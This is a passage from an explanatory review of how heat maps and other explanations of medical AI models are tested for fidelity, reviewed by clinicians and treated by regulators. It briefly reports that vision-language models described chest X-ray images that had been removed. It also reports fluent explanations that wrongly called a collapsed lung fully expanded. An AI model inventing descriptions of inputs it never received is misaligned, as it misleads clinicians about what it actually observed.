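Even a high overlap score may provide little information about the individual patient, because many diseases tend to appear in the same places from patient to patient. Fluid around the lungs usually collects at the bottom of the chest, so a map that highlights that area in every patient will often be right.

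A 2026 audit from the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared heat maps from four vision-language models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5) with radiologists' markings in three public datasets and an extra group of patients with a collapsed lung. The baseline was a set of templates showing where each disease occurs on average. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) that none of the models located disease more accurately than the templates in typical cases. In atypical cases, where the disease was far from its average position, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma-4B did respond to the particular image.

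An invented example shows why the atypical cases matter so much. Suppose the disease is in its usual place in 80 of 100 patients.

| | Hits, 80 typical cases | Hits, 20 atypical cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Heat map | 74 | 8 | 82% |

The heat map and the template have almost the same total number of hits, and the heat map does worse in typical cases. But its eight hits in atypical cases are evidence that it contains information about the patient, which the template by definition does not.

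For the audit, two radiologists also rated heat maps from 124 cases. MAIRA-2 had the best overlap score, but The New Indian Express reports that the radiologists rated MedGemma higher. The researchers suggest that a broader map may be more useful for seeing how far a disease extends. With only two radiologists, personal taste may also have affected the ratings. Neither ranking measures fidelity, since both compare the map with what a radiologist would look for.

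The team also found that removing diagnostic information made the models less accurate at locating disease. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, thinks the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heat map. If so, the map shows where the diagnosed disease would be expected rather than what led to the diagnosis.

*Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) uses a simpler control that needs no templates. It moves the box that a model predicts to another position. If the moved box scores nearly as well, the original score depends little on where the model placed the box. This control is standard for everyday photographs but seems to be new for chest X-rays. The paper also shows that technical choices, such as the threshold for turning a heat map into a box, can change a score by more than the reported difference between two methods.

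Sadanandan and Behzadan moved and resized the radiologist's box on 637 X-rays from a Spanish dataset and measured how much the basic MedGemma model's attention overlapped with each version. The original box had the lowest overlap score of the four positions and sizes they tried, at 0.037, compared with 0.042 for a shifted box and 0.052 for a random box far away.

Their results on a second dataset were more mixed. They stress that no vision-language model put more than 22% of its heat map inside the radiologist's outline. But one of the two ordinary classifiers used as positive controls put only 20.9% there, so this figure does not distinguish good maps from bad ones. Some of the vision-language maps also matched the true outlines clearly better than shuffled ones.

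### Hiding part of the image

A more direct test than those so far is to compare the heat map with the model's behaviour on real evidence, by hiding or changing that evidence and seeing whether the prediction changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each X-ray into 256 patches, covered them one at a time with grey, and recorded how far the prediction moved from the model's original answer. This gives a second map, showing how much each patch affects the answer. A faithful heat map should rank the patches similarly.

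For MedGemma, the rank correlation was −0.098. In a version fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently, it was −0.168, so more consistent answers did not come with a more faithful map. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding a patch could hardly affect it and there was almost nothing for its heat map to explain. On another dataset, the correlations for MedGemma were slightly positive (0.05 to 0.06). The sign is therefore not very informative, but all of these values are far too low for a useful explanation.

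Hiding one patch at a time can miss patches that the model uses. Suppose a model reports fluid if it finds fluid in either of two patches, and both contain some. Hiding one patch changes nothing because the other is still visible, so both patches get zero, although a faithful map should highlight both. Some of the mismatch could come from cases like this. The paper's tables also don't give this correlation for the control classifiers, so it is hard to know how high a good heat map would score.

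### Does the model need the image?

LLaVA-RAD's result suggests checking whether a vision-language model uses the image at all before testing any heat map. The model may answer from the wording of the question, in which case no part of the image explains the answer. NDTV reports that researchers silently removed the images from six vision benchmarks, some of them medical. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 still described the missing images and reached 70–80% accuracy.

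Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, examined eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Two were language models that received only the question. One of these, MedGemma-27B-text, was right 55.3% of the time, better than two models that did receive the image. On 452 questions in which the disease was always present, where answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%, it scored 91.8%, higher than all three multimodal models that use the image.

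To find out which systems use the image, the team kept the question but replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same diagnosis and change if the new patient has the opposite one. The team also hid either the region a radiologist had marked or a region of equal size elsewhere, usually the mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers that changed.

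| System | Other patient, same diagnosis | Other patient, opposite diagnosis | Marked region hidden | Equal region hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifier (image only) | 17.7 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | Too few cases | Too few cases |
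| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A perfect system would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the diagnosis stayed the same as when it reversed, so its answers depended on the image but not on the disease. The other four clearly used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the image was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis.

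The RAD-DINO classifier responded best to the swaps but hardly reacted when the team hid the marked region. It may have used evidence elsewhere in the image, including a shortcut. Hiding the region may also have distorted the result. Given random noise, this classifier answered "yes" 76.6% of the time, while the three language models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered. The disease was present in every case with a marked region, so a correct answer could only change from "yes" to "no". A system that tends to answer "no" to strange images would therefore seem to rely more on the marked region than one that tends to answer "yes". Comparing the result with hiding an equal region elsewhere reduces this problem but probably does not remove it.

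Swapping patients avoids unnatural images, but it also changes everything else about the patient. People with the opposite diagnosis may more often have a chest drain, or a scan from a different machine. When Lotfinia and colleagues looked only at swaps in which all the X-rays were taken from the same direction, the gap between the first two columns was 16 to 34 points for the four systems that use the image, compared with 23 to 42 in all cases. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from the view rather than the disease. A swap test shows that a system uses the image, but not whether it relies on the lesion or on one of these other differences.

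These models were also less accurate than two radiologists, who scored 86% and 82% on 200 balanced cases. The models scored between 50% and 73% on the same cases.

### Editing one finding into an X-ray

An ideal test would add a disease to a patient's X-ray and leave everything else unchanged. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that attempts this from a written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". The edited X-ray is a counterfactual image, meaning one altered to show what change would alter the prediction. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 800 edited X-rays between them and considered 93% realistic. They saw no real X-rays for comparison, so that figure may be too high. For six of the eight diseases, the requested finding appeared in 89–99% of the images.

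The team then added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and checked how the predictions of four existing models changed. Only the prediction for the added disease should have changed much, but all four models also raised their scores for other diseases. Even the least affected model raised its scores for every other finding when the program added a lung mass. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for predicting another, perhaps because sick patients often have several.

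That conclusion depends on the program adding only what the team requested, but it often added more. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema (fluid in the lungs), and in 35–50% of those with other added findings. A model that detects one of these enlarged hearts is correct. The evidence is stronger when the score rises for a disease that the edit did not introduce, such as a hernia after the program adds oedema, though the edit could also leave traces that people cannot see.

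Adding the edited images to the training data raised a network's AUC by 3–19% on two datasets. But each edited image had only one added finding, and the network then tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

Edits can also test a heat map. If the program adds a mass and the prediction rises, a faithful map should highlight the mass. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used edited X-rays to evaluate 11 attribution methods on six models. This is stricter than comparing a map with a radiologist's outline, which shows where the disease is but not what affects the prediction.

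### What a clinical explanation should satisfy

Fidelity is only one of the things a hospital needs from an explanation. Jin, Li and colleagues (2023) drew up the Clinical XAI Guidelines (XAI stands for explainable AI), which set five criteria:

1. **Understandability.** Clinicians can understand the explanation without technical training.
2. **Clinical relevance.** It fits the way clinicians reason about the decision.
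3. **Truthfulness.** It is faithful to the model.
4. **Informative plausibility.** How plausible it looks helps the clinician judge whether the prediction is right.
5. **Computational efficiency.** It arrives fast enough to be of use.

A developer uses the first two criteria to choose a form of explanation, such as a heat map, and the other three to choose a method for producing it.

An explanation with informative plausibility looks more sensible when the model is right than when it is wrong. A radiologist learns nothing from a heat map that looks equally sensible in both cases. But this criterion is not enough unless the explanation is also truthful. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, the highlights look sensible only when the answer is right, so they are very informative about the answer's quality, but they don't show how the model reached it.

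Jin, Li and colleagues applied their guidelines to 16 heat-map methods on two clinical tasks that combine several types of scan. They judged all 16 insufficient for clinical use because the methods failed on truthfulness and informative plausibility. A heat map that is easy for a doctor to read can therefore still be unsafe to rely on.

### Matching the test to the failure, at every site

No single test covers all the ways an explanation can fail.

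| Test | Failure it can detect | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion or insertion | The model hardly needs the top-ranked features | The model may have reacted to the fill, or the features may be suppressors |
| Deletion with retraining | The top-ranked features add no information to the rest | The original model may not use those features |
| Randomised weights | The heat map hardly depends on what the network learned | The map may change with the weights and still be wrong |
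| Synthetic data | The method credits features unrelated to the outcome | The method may behave differently on real patients |
| Overlap with outlines, against a location baseline | The map misses the disease or only shows its usual position | The model may use something else in the same place |
| Hiding, swapping or editing evidence | The model ignores the disease, or the map disagrees with what affects the prediction | The change may have altered something besides the disease |

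An explanation that passes a test at one hospital may fail it at another. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the DenseNet's hit rate was 48.7% on images from the NIH, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% at two Vietnamese hospitals. The network may have behaved the same way throughout, since the radiologists probably marked different diseases at different hospitals, but a developer with only the Stanford figure would expect too much in Vietnam. Sadanandan and Behzadan found a similar difference with CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest X-rays. In the Vietnamese data, hiding the radiologist's box affected its answers far more than hiding a random region, but in the Spanish data it made no clear difference.

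Results depend on the disease as much as on the hospital. In Lotfinia and colleagues' swap test, the systems that use the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed fewer than 6% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that missed all 432 cases of collapsed lung in a dataset. For one of these X-rays, both models produced fluent anatomical explanations stating that the lungs were fully expanded.

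In a swap test, developers with pooled data should take the replacement X-ray from the same hospital, scanner and view as the original. Otherwise, a model that can detect the hospital could pass by responding to the change of hospital.

Testing each subgroup separately requires enough patients in each. Gemma-4-26B changed 72.1% of its correct answers when the team hid the marked region in X-rays taken from behind, but only 21.0% in those taken from the front, the usual view for patients too ill to stand. The first figure comes from 61 images, so its margin of error is about 11 percentage points. With 20 images, which may be all that a small hospital has for a rare disease, the margin would be about 20 points.

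## Reviewing explanations with clinicians, in studies and under regulation

Many developers skip the tests in the previous section and instead ask clinicians whether an explanation makes sense. This measures plausibility, because clinicians compare the explanation with what they already know. Clinicians can contribute more if researchers ask them to describe what they see and then check those descriptions against the model.

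### Asking clinicians whether they agree

Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, surveyed nine laboratory staff about a neural network that identifies white blood cells in microscope images. The network works on pixels, so the team measured features a person would recognise, such as cell size and nucleus roundness. They then trained a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, to predict the network's outputs from these features, and used the forest's SHAP values as the explanation of the network.

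Each participant saw 18 images, each with a prediction and an explanation, and said whether the explanation matched their own reasoning. They agreed or somewhat agreed in 157 of 162 answers (96.9%). Three of the five negative answers concerned a single cell that participants thought belonged to a different type, so they were apparently objecting to the network's diagnosis rather than to the explanation.

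The survey shows that the explanations resemble how trained staff identify cells, but not that the network identifies them that way. The forest gave the same answer as the network in 98.9% of cases. Cheong and colleagues take this as evidence of faithfulness, but two models can reach the same answers from different evidence. The network is nearly always right, so any good classifier will usually agree with it, even one that never saw its predictions. A second forest, trained on the experts' labels instead of the network's predictions, was about as accurate as the first (average precision 99.2%, against 99.0%). The team accepts that the network may rely partly on shortcuts specific to its datasets.

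In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked 12 cardiologists about a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. A language model had turned the detection model's SHAP values into short written reports.

| Statement | Cardiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
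| The report increases trust in the prediction | 11 of 12 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| I would be comfortable using this as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

None of the five survey statements is about whether the report describes the model correctly, which the cardiologists could not have known. Both published example reports explain correct predictions, so they don't show how the cardiologists would have reacted to a convincing report for a wrong prediction. Khalid and colleagues call the survey early feedback, not clinical validation, but they also say the increase in trust directly addresses the "black box" problem.

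Experts can also approve of how an explanation is presented when the method behind it often fails. In *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025) altered heart recordings to show what would change a model's diagnosis, and asked three experts about the readability, clarity and amount of information in the displays. The feedback was positive, but these questions could not reveal how often the alterations worked. The alterations produced the intended diagnosis in 98.9% of cases for heart attacks but only 13.2% for hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle.

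### When the expected features come out on top

Khalid and colleagues found that their model relied most on the width of the main spike in the heartbeat, the time to the next beat and the height of the T wave, which follows the spike. A cardiologist would look at these first, and the team concludes that the model has not learned spurious correlations.

This argument is circular because the explanation is accepted for fitting medical knowledge, then used as evidence that the model follows medical knowledge. The designers had also chosen many of the model's 40 features on clinical grounds, so some familiar ones were likely to rank highly. The fifth most important feature was the energy in one band of a wavelet transform, a mathematical decomposition of the signal. Few cardiologists would have any expectations about this feature, so comparing the explanation with their expectations cannot reveal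 a problem with it.

A model can also use a familiar feature as a shortcut. T wave height depends on electrode placement as well as on the heart. If one clinic places the electrodes differently and treats sicker patients, the model could use the T wave partly to identify the clinic, and the ranking would look the same either way.

The value of a plausible ranking depends on how often a faulty model would produce one too. Suppose that half of all models are sound, that 95% of the sound ones rank known risk factors at the top, and that 80% of models with a serious shortcut do so as well. After seeing the expected ranking, the probability that the model is sound is

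$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.80}\approx0.54.$$

The check has raised our confidence from 50% to 54%. It would be much more informative if faulty models rarely produced plausible rankings, but developers seldom measure how often this happens.

Kidney disease is probably the clearest example. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, reviewed 169 studies and found that 122 detect disease that is already present. Doctors define the disease using creatinine and filtration measures derived from it, and many of these models receive one or the other as input. An accurate model will almost inevitably rank these inputs highly, and the reviewers say such models may be "primarily rediscovering" the definition. Repeated findings add less evidence than they seem to, because 60 of the studies used the same public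 dataset of 400 cases or a direct copy of it.

### How often studies check their explanations

Three reviews give an idea of current practice. Mozolewski and colleagues report the cardiology figures from a 2024 review by Salih and colleagues. The cancer figures come from Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, and the kidney figures come from Suleiman and colleagues.

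| Field | Studies | How they checked explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiology | 213 | 43% did not; 37% only compared them with the literature; 11% involved clinical experts; 11% used statistical or similar tests |
| Cancer imaging | 371 | 48% did not; 28% asked experts or users; 20% used mixed methods; 3% used quantitative measures; 2% used clinical knowledge |
| Kidney disease | 169 | Only 16 explained their models at all, and none had clinicians validate the explanations comprehensively |

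More than a third of the cardiology studies checked explanations only by comparing them with the literature, which is the circular check described above. In cancer imaging, only ten studies used quantitative measures as their main check. These counts are also a poor guide to the quality of the checks, because a short questionnaire and a careful blinded experiment both count as involving experts.

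### Asking dermatologists what changed

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes such as moles. Two are smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two are academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), and the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is an imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition. The dermatologists in the study only had to say how two pictures differed, not whether an explanation was good.

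The audit had five steps:

1. **Generate.** For each classifier, the team trained another network to alter a photograph of a skin lesion in two ways, so that the classifier would call one version benign and the other malignant.
2. **Screen.** They discarded pairs that the classifier did not place on opposite sides of its decision threshold, and pairs with visible artefacts.
3. **Describe.** Two dermatologists independently examined the pairs in a randomised, blinded procedure. They said which image looked more like melanoma and then listed the differences in their own words.
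4. **Aggregate.** Over thousands of pairs, the team counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction. A feature pointed towards malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.
5. **Check.** They changed one of the reported features directly in real photographs and recorded how the predictions moved.

The first step determines whether the differences mean anything. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original photograph and $G(x,c)$ the version altered to reach a target score $c$. Training pushes the generator towards

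$$f(G(x,c))\approx c\qquad\text{and}\qquad G(G(x,c),f(x))\approx x.$$

The first condition makes the alteration change the prediction. The second keeps the altered image similar to the original by requiring that the generator can turn it back into the original. Another network is trained to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator to make realistic images.

In an earlier version of this technique, that further network compared altered images only with real photographs that had received the target prediction. If photographs with malignant predictions often contained a ruler, the generator would learn to draw rulers even if they had no effect on the classifier, because they would make an altered image look more like those photographs. To avoid this, DeGrave and colleagues compared the altered images with all the real photographs. Without that change, the dermatologists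 could have reported differences that didn't affect the classifier.

They found that all five classifiers used the darkness of the lesion more than any other feature. Like dermatologists, the classifiers rated darker lesions as more likely to be malignant, except when ModelDerm analysed images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. ModelDerm had never been trained on such images. Several classifiers also used the number of colours in the lesion or irregular pigment patterns, which dermatologists look for too.

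Other differences were in the skin around the lesion. Hair usually made the classifiers rate dermatoscope images as more benign. Pinker skin was a difference in up to 42% of pairs, and it made some classifiers more likely to predict melanoma and others less likely. Because the pink tint often covered the whole image, the team suspected lighting or colour balance. A tint, like scanner noise, has no particular location for a heat map to mark. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that heat maps are also unsuited to overlapping features.

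The colour finding was also the one the team could check independently. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs by computer, and the models' scores changed in the directions the dermatologists' descriptions had suggested. DeepDerm scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma scored them as more malignant. The largest average change was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could easily move a borderline lesion across the threshold.

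This is strong evidence because the second experiment did not use the generator or the dermatologists. Nobody had to suspect colour balance in advance, which is an advantage over the hospital-tag experiments described earlier, where people mostly noticed a shortcut if they already suspected it.

Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers were more accurate at diagnosis. Surveys that use agreement with clinicians as a measure of quality can therefore favor a model that is worse at the task.

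### What generated images leave uncertain

The team could not check most of the other findings in the same way, because there was no reliable method for adding, for example, an irregular pigment pattern to a photograph without changing anything else. For those features, the evidence depends on the assumption that the generator made only changes that affect the prediction.

A single generated change can also reflect several possible causes. Malignant versions of ordinary photographs often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on light skin. The classifier may treat dark skin as a sign of melanoma, or it may react to dim lighting. The images don't show which, but either would be a reason to test the classifier carefully on patients with dark skin.

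The counts also don't measure a feature's importance. A feature may appear in many pairs because it is common in the dataset, easy for the generator to draw or easy for a dermatologist to notice. Dermatologists might not record a subtle change that has a large effect, or a pattern that has no name in dermatology. Rare cues, such as a sticking plaster in the photograph, may not appear at all.

An audit like this also requires access to the model. Developers of several other well-known classifiers declined to share their models, and DeGrave and colleagues had to extract the two apps' networks from the apps' phone installation files.

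### Does the highlighted pattern mean what it seems to mean?

Dermatologists in the audit could describe a difference because they saw two images side by side, but a radiologist with one heat map has to guess what the highlighted area represents. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic match*, propose treating that guess as a hypothesis and testing it on other cases.

In an example from Cynthia Rudin, a heat map for the label "Siberian husky" highlights a dog's face and seems reasonable. The heat map for the absurd label "transverse flute" on the same photograph looks almost identical, so a viewer who took the first map to show that the network had recognised a husky was only assuming it.

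Suppose a heat map produces the explanation $e$, and a clinician's hypothesis is that it highlights a collapsed lung. Cinà and colleagues ask whether every case with an explanation similar to $e$ fits the hypothesis, and whether every case that fits the hypothesis produces a similar explanation. There is a semantic match if the answer to both is yes. In practice one would probably count how often each holds, and compare the hypothesis with a rival. In this invented example, 50 X-rays have similar heat maps:

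| Hypothesis | Similar heat maps that fit it | Fitting cases with a similar heat map |
|---|---|---|
| The map highlights a collapsed lung | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 80 (50%) |
| The map highlights a chest drain | 48 of 50 (96%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |

A radiologist who looked only at the first row might be fairly satisfied, but the drain hypothesis fits the maps better. The comparison works only because some patients have a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, both hypotheses would get the same score.

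Cinà and colleagues present the idea without data and say that a full test still has to be developed. Someone would have to decide how similar two heat maps must be to count as a match, and would have to label each case for the concept. Even a match would not show that the heat map is faithful to the network.

They argue that tables of patient data avoid the problem, because a clinician who knows what a field means can sensibly disagree with the explanation, for instance by pointing out that a drug caused a high blood pressure reading. This is too optimistic for pooled data, because a clinician can infer a field's meaning from its name only if every hospital fills it in the same way, as the heart rates of 0 in the pneumonia records show.

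### Single words in clinical notes

A word in a clinical note usually means something by itself, unlike a pixel in an image, but many medical concepts need several words. For example, "chronic kidney disease" is one diagnosis, but an attribution method that scores each word separately may attribute most of the prediction to "chronic".

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, studied this with 467 discharge summaries from patients with kidney stones. They trained a language model to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median, and used LIME to explain its predictions. Across 20 summaries, the ten highest-ranked words or symbols often included "no", "and", "Your", numbers and underscores. After the team filtered these out, the list looked much more medical, with words like "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy"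 (an examination of the bladder with a camera).

The filtered list is more plausible but may be less faithful. "No" reverses the meaning of "no fever", so a good model should use it. The underscores might also matter, because they replace names, dates and other identifying details in this database, and a longer stay could leave more dates to remove and so more underscores. A reviewer who sees only the cleaned list could not spot such a shortcut.

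Long lists also make it easy to read too much into an explanation. Removing the first one or two words usually reduced the model's confidence sharply, but removing more after the first three or four made little difference, so a clinician who looks for a medical reason for the ninth word is probably wasting time.

Another difficulty with LIME is that it deletes words from text at random, producing notes that no doctor would write. Miok and colleagues made 500 such versions of an invented note about a woman with chest pain. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including one that had lost most of its grammar. That share is hard to interpret without the score for the intact note, since a model that was confident about the intact note may reasonably stay confident after a few words are removed. Still, the explanation depends partly on how the model handles broken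 sentences.

They recommend scoring phrases or medical entities instead of single words. Showing each phrase in its original sentence would also help clinicians reviewing the explanation see, for example, whether the patient had a fever.

### A review protocol

These studies suggest a procedure that a hospital could use to review explanations. No study used the whole procedure, so there is less evidence for it than for its individual parts.

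1. **Write down expectations first.** Before seeing any explanations, clinicians list the features they expect to matter, the direction of each effect and possible artefacts of local practice. Cheong and colleagues had experts rank features for each cell type, though they used the rankings to decide which features to remove. Comparing them with the SHAP rankings would have tested a prediction.
2. **Fix the settings.** Analysts choose the explanation method and record its assumptions before the review, so that they cannot try several versions and keep the most plausible. Sarpong and Commey list five choices to consider: what the absence of a feature means, the reference, the path from the reference to the patient, the kind of perturbation, and the rule for passing credit through a network. Not every method uses all five.
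3. **Sample cases from every site.** The sample includes wrong predictions, unusual presentations and enough patients from small hospitals. Typical cases that the model got right are the ones in which almost any explanation will look sensible.
4. **Add decoys.** Some explanations come from altered models, such as a network with random weights or one that the team deliberately trained to use a shortcut. They look the same on the page as the real ones.
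5. **Blind the reviewers.** At least two clinicians work independently, without knowing which explanations are decoys or whether the prediction was right. They describe what the explanation shows before they judge it.
6. **Report disagreement.** The results show how often reviewers accepted real explanations and decoys, separately for each site, and how far the reviewers agreed with each other.
7. **Test the findings on the model.** If a reviewer suspects a side marker or a colour tint, the developers change it and record what happens to the prediction.

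The decoys provide a baseline for the approval rate. If reviewers accept 97% of real explanations but only 40% of decoys from a random network, the real ones clearly contain something the reviewers recognise. If they also accept 95% of the decoys, the 97% approval rate is little evidence of this. The shortcut decoys test whether reviewers can detect that kind of fault. If reviewers accept most of these, their approval of the real model does not rule out a similar fault.

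Agreement between reviewers needs similar care. Suppose two reviewers each reject three of 100 explanations, but never the same ones. They agree on 94% of the cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.94-0.9418}{1-0.9418}\approx-0.03,$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each reviewer rejected 3% at random ($0.97^2+0.03^2$). So the reviewers have not agreed at all about which explanations are bad. A single average would hide this, and it could hide a problem at one hospital too. An overall approval rate of 97% is compatible with 70% at a hospital that supplies 5% of the cases.

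Reviewers can disagree without any of them being wrong. A clinician may reject an explanation because their hospital uses a test for a different purpose, and averaging the reviewers' votes would discard this useful information about the data. When reviewers are surprised by a feature that nobody listed in advance, it should be investigated, since it could be a shortcut, a suppressor or a real discovery. The tests on the model help to distinguish these.

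### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI in medical products for cancer diagnosis as high-risk. According to Fotopoulos and colleagues, its transparency rule requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide clear instructions and allow for human oversight. The Act does not prescribe a post-hoc explanation or a test of whether an explanation matches the model.

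These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that the Council approved the change on 29 June. The rules for high-risk AI inside products, the category relevant to most medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk transparency rule does not yet bind the makers of diagnostic models, although medical device law does.

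What the rule requires in practice may also change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) says that the provisional agreement in May included a way to limit the Act's requirements for medical devices where device law already imposes similar ones. Later legislation was to set out the details. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the delay is meant to leave time for technical standards. Those standards could cover explanations in more detail than the Act does.

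In 2016, the United States Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, on the condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so most of the networks described above do not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not made interpretability a condition of clearance for the software it regulates. In 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles that encourage developers to communicate a model's logic when it is available. Neither the statute nor these principles require a fidelity test. The FDA revises its guidance more often than Congress revises the law, so developers should check for newer requirements before applying.

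Evidence from use is also limited. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 717 FDA-authorized radiology devices, of which only 33 had been tested prospectively and 56 had been tested with a person involved.

The British regulator, the MHRA, convened a group of clinicians, data scientists and regulators to discuss explanations in medical devices. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's conclusions. The group saw explanations as important for safety but worried that clinicians would rely too much on AI suggestions. The paper also describes explanations as a way to validate a model directly, by showing that its predictions use reliable clinical variables and are consistent with clinical knowledge.

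A regulator that accepted that as sufficient would be accepting the circular argument from the heartbeat study. A manufacturer could submit a plausible explanation that does not match its model, and the reviewers would have no reason to object. A regulator that treats explanations as evidence of safety could instead ask for a fidelity test at each type of hospital where the device will be used, and for the reviewers' verdicts on decoys.

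## Feeding clinicians' corrections back into the model

When a review finds that a network relies on a side marker or a colour tint, the developers still have to fix the network. Most methods follow the same loop: developers explain the model's predictions, an expert marks what is wrong, and the developers change the model or its training data and test it again. The expert may mark a region of an image, an altered picture, a concept inside the network or a curve in an additive model.

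### Penalties on attributions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let an expert mark the inputs that should not matter in each case, such as the pixels of a hospital tag. They then train the network with the loss

$$L=\underbrace{-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n,d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2.$$

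Here $n$ runs over cases, $d$ over inputs and $k$ over classes. The label $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the predicted probability, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the expert marked input $d$ as irrelevant in case $n$. The "right answers" term is the usual prediction loss. The "right reasons" term is the squared gradient at the marked inputs, which is large if a small change there would alter the prediction. The last term keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small.

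In a logistic regression that gives feature $d$ the weight $w_d$ and predicts a probability $p$, marking that feature adds a penalty of $\lambda_1(1-2p)^2w_d^2$. Training therefore shrinks the feature's weight. The penalty is strongest when the model is confident and disappears at $p=0.5$.

Ross and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified only 55% of the test images correctly, compared with 96% for a network trained and tested on digits without squares. Penalising the gradients in the squares overcame the problem. In a simpler experiment, about 1,000 marked images were enough to make a network switch from one rule to another, or 50 if every training batch included some of them. An expert may therefore not need to mark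 a whole dataset.

The penalty discourages the model from using inputs that an expert has marked but does not forbid it, because the marks can be imprecise. The method also assumes that the gradient accurately reflects how the model uses its inputs. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so a network's prediction could stay the same when the tag fades slightly but still change if the tag disappeared.

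A later method, CDEP, applied the same approach to photographs of skin lesions. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) reports that many of the benign lesions in the dataset, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch beside them, so a network could learn to call a melanoma benign if the patient wore a patch. CDEP replaces the gradient with contextual decomposition, which calculates how much a chosen group of pixels contributes to the output, and penalises any contribution from the patches. A test set from the same source cannot show the benefit on patched images, because they are all benign and a network that relies on the patch would still classify them correctly.

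Experts can also indicate which image regions a model should use. Nation.Cymru's *Radiologists’ eye movements help Welsh team build smarter medical AI tools* (2025) describes a team that recorded more than 100,000 eye movements from 13 radiologists reading fewer than 200 chest X-rays. The team trained a model to predict where radiologists look. Using this model to guide other systems improved diagnostic performance by up to 1.5%, but that gain does not show that the systems relied less on shortcuts. Radiologists also look at many regions where they find nothing, so their gaze is a rough guide to the evidence.

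### Choosing which cases the expert sees

Explanatory interactive learning turns these corrections into a repeated exchange:

1. **Query.** The software selects a case, often one on which the model is uncertain, and shows the expert the prediction with its explanation.
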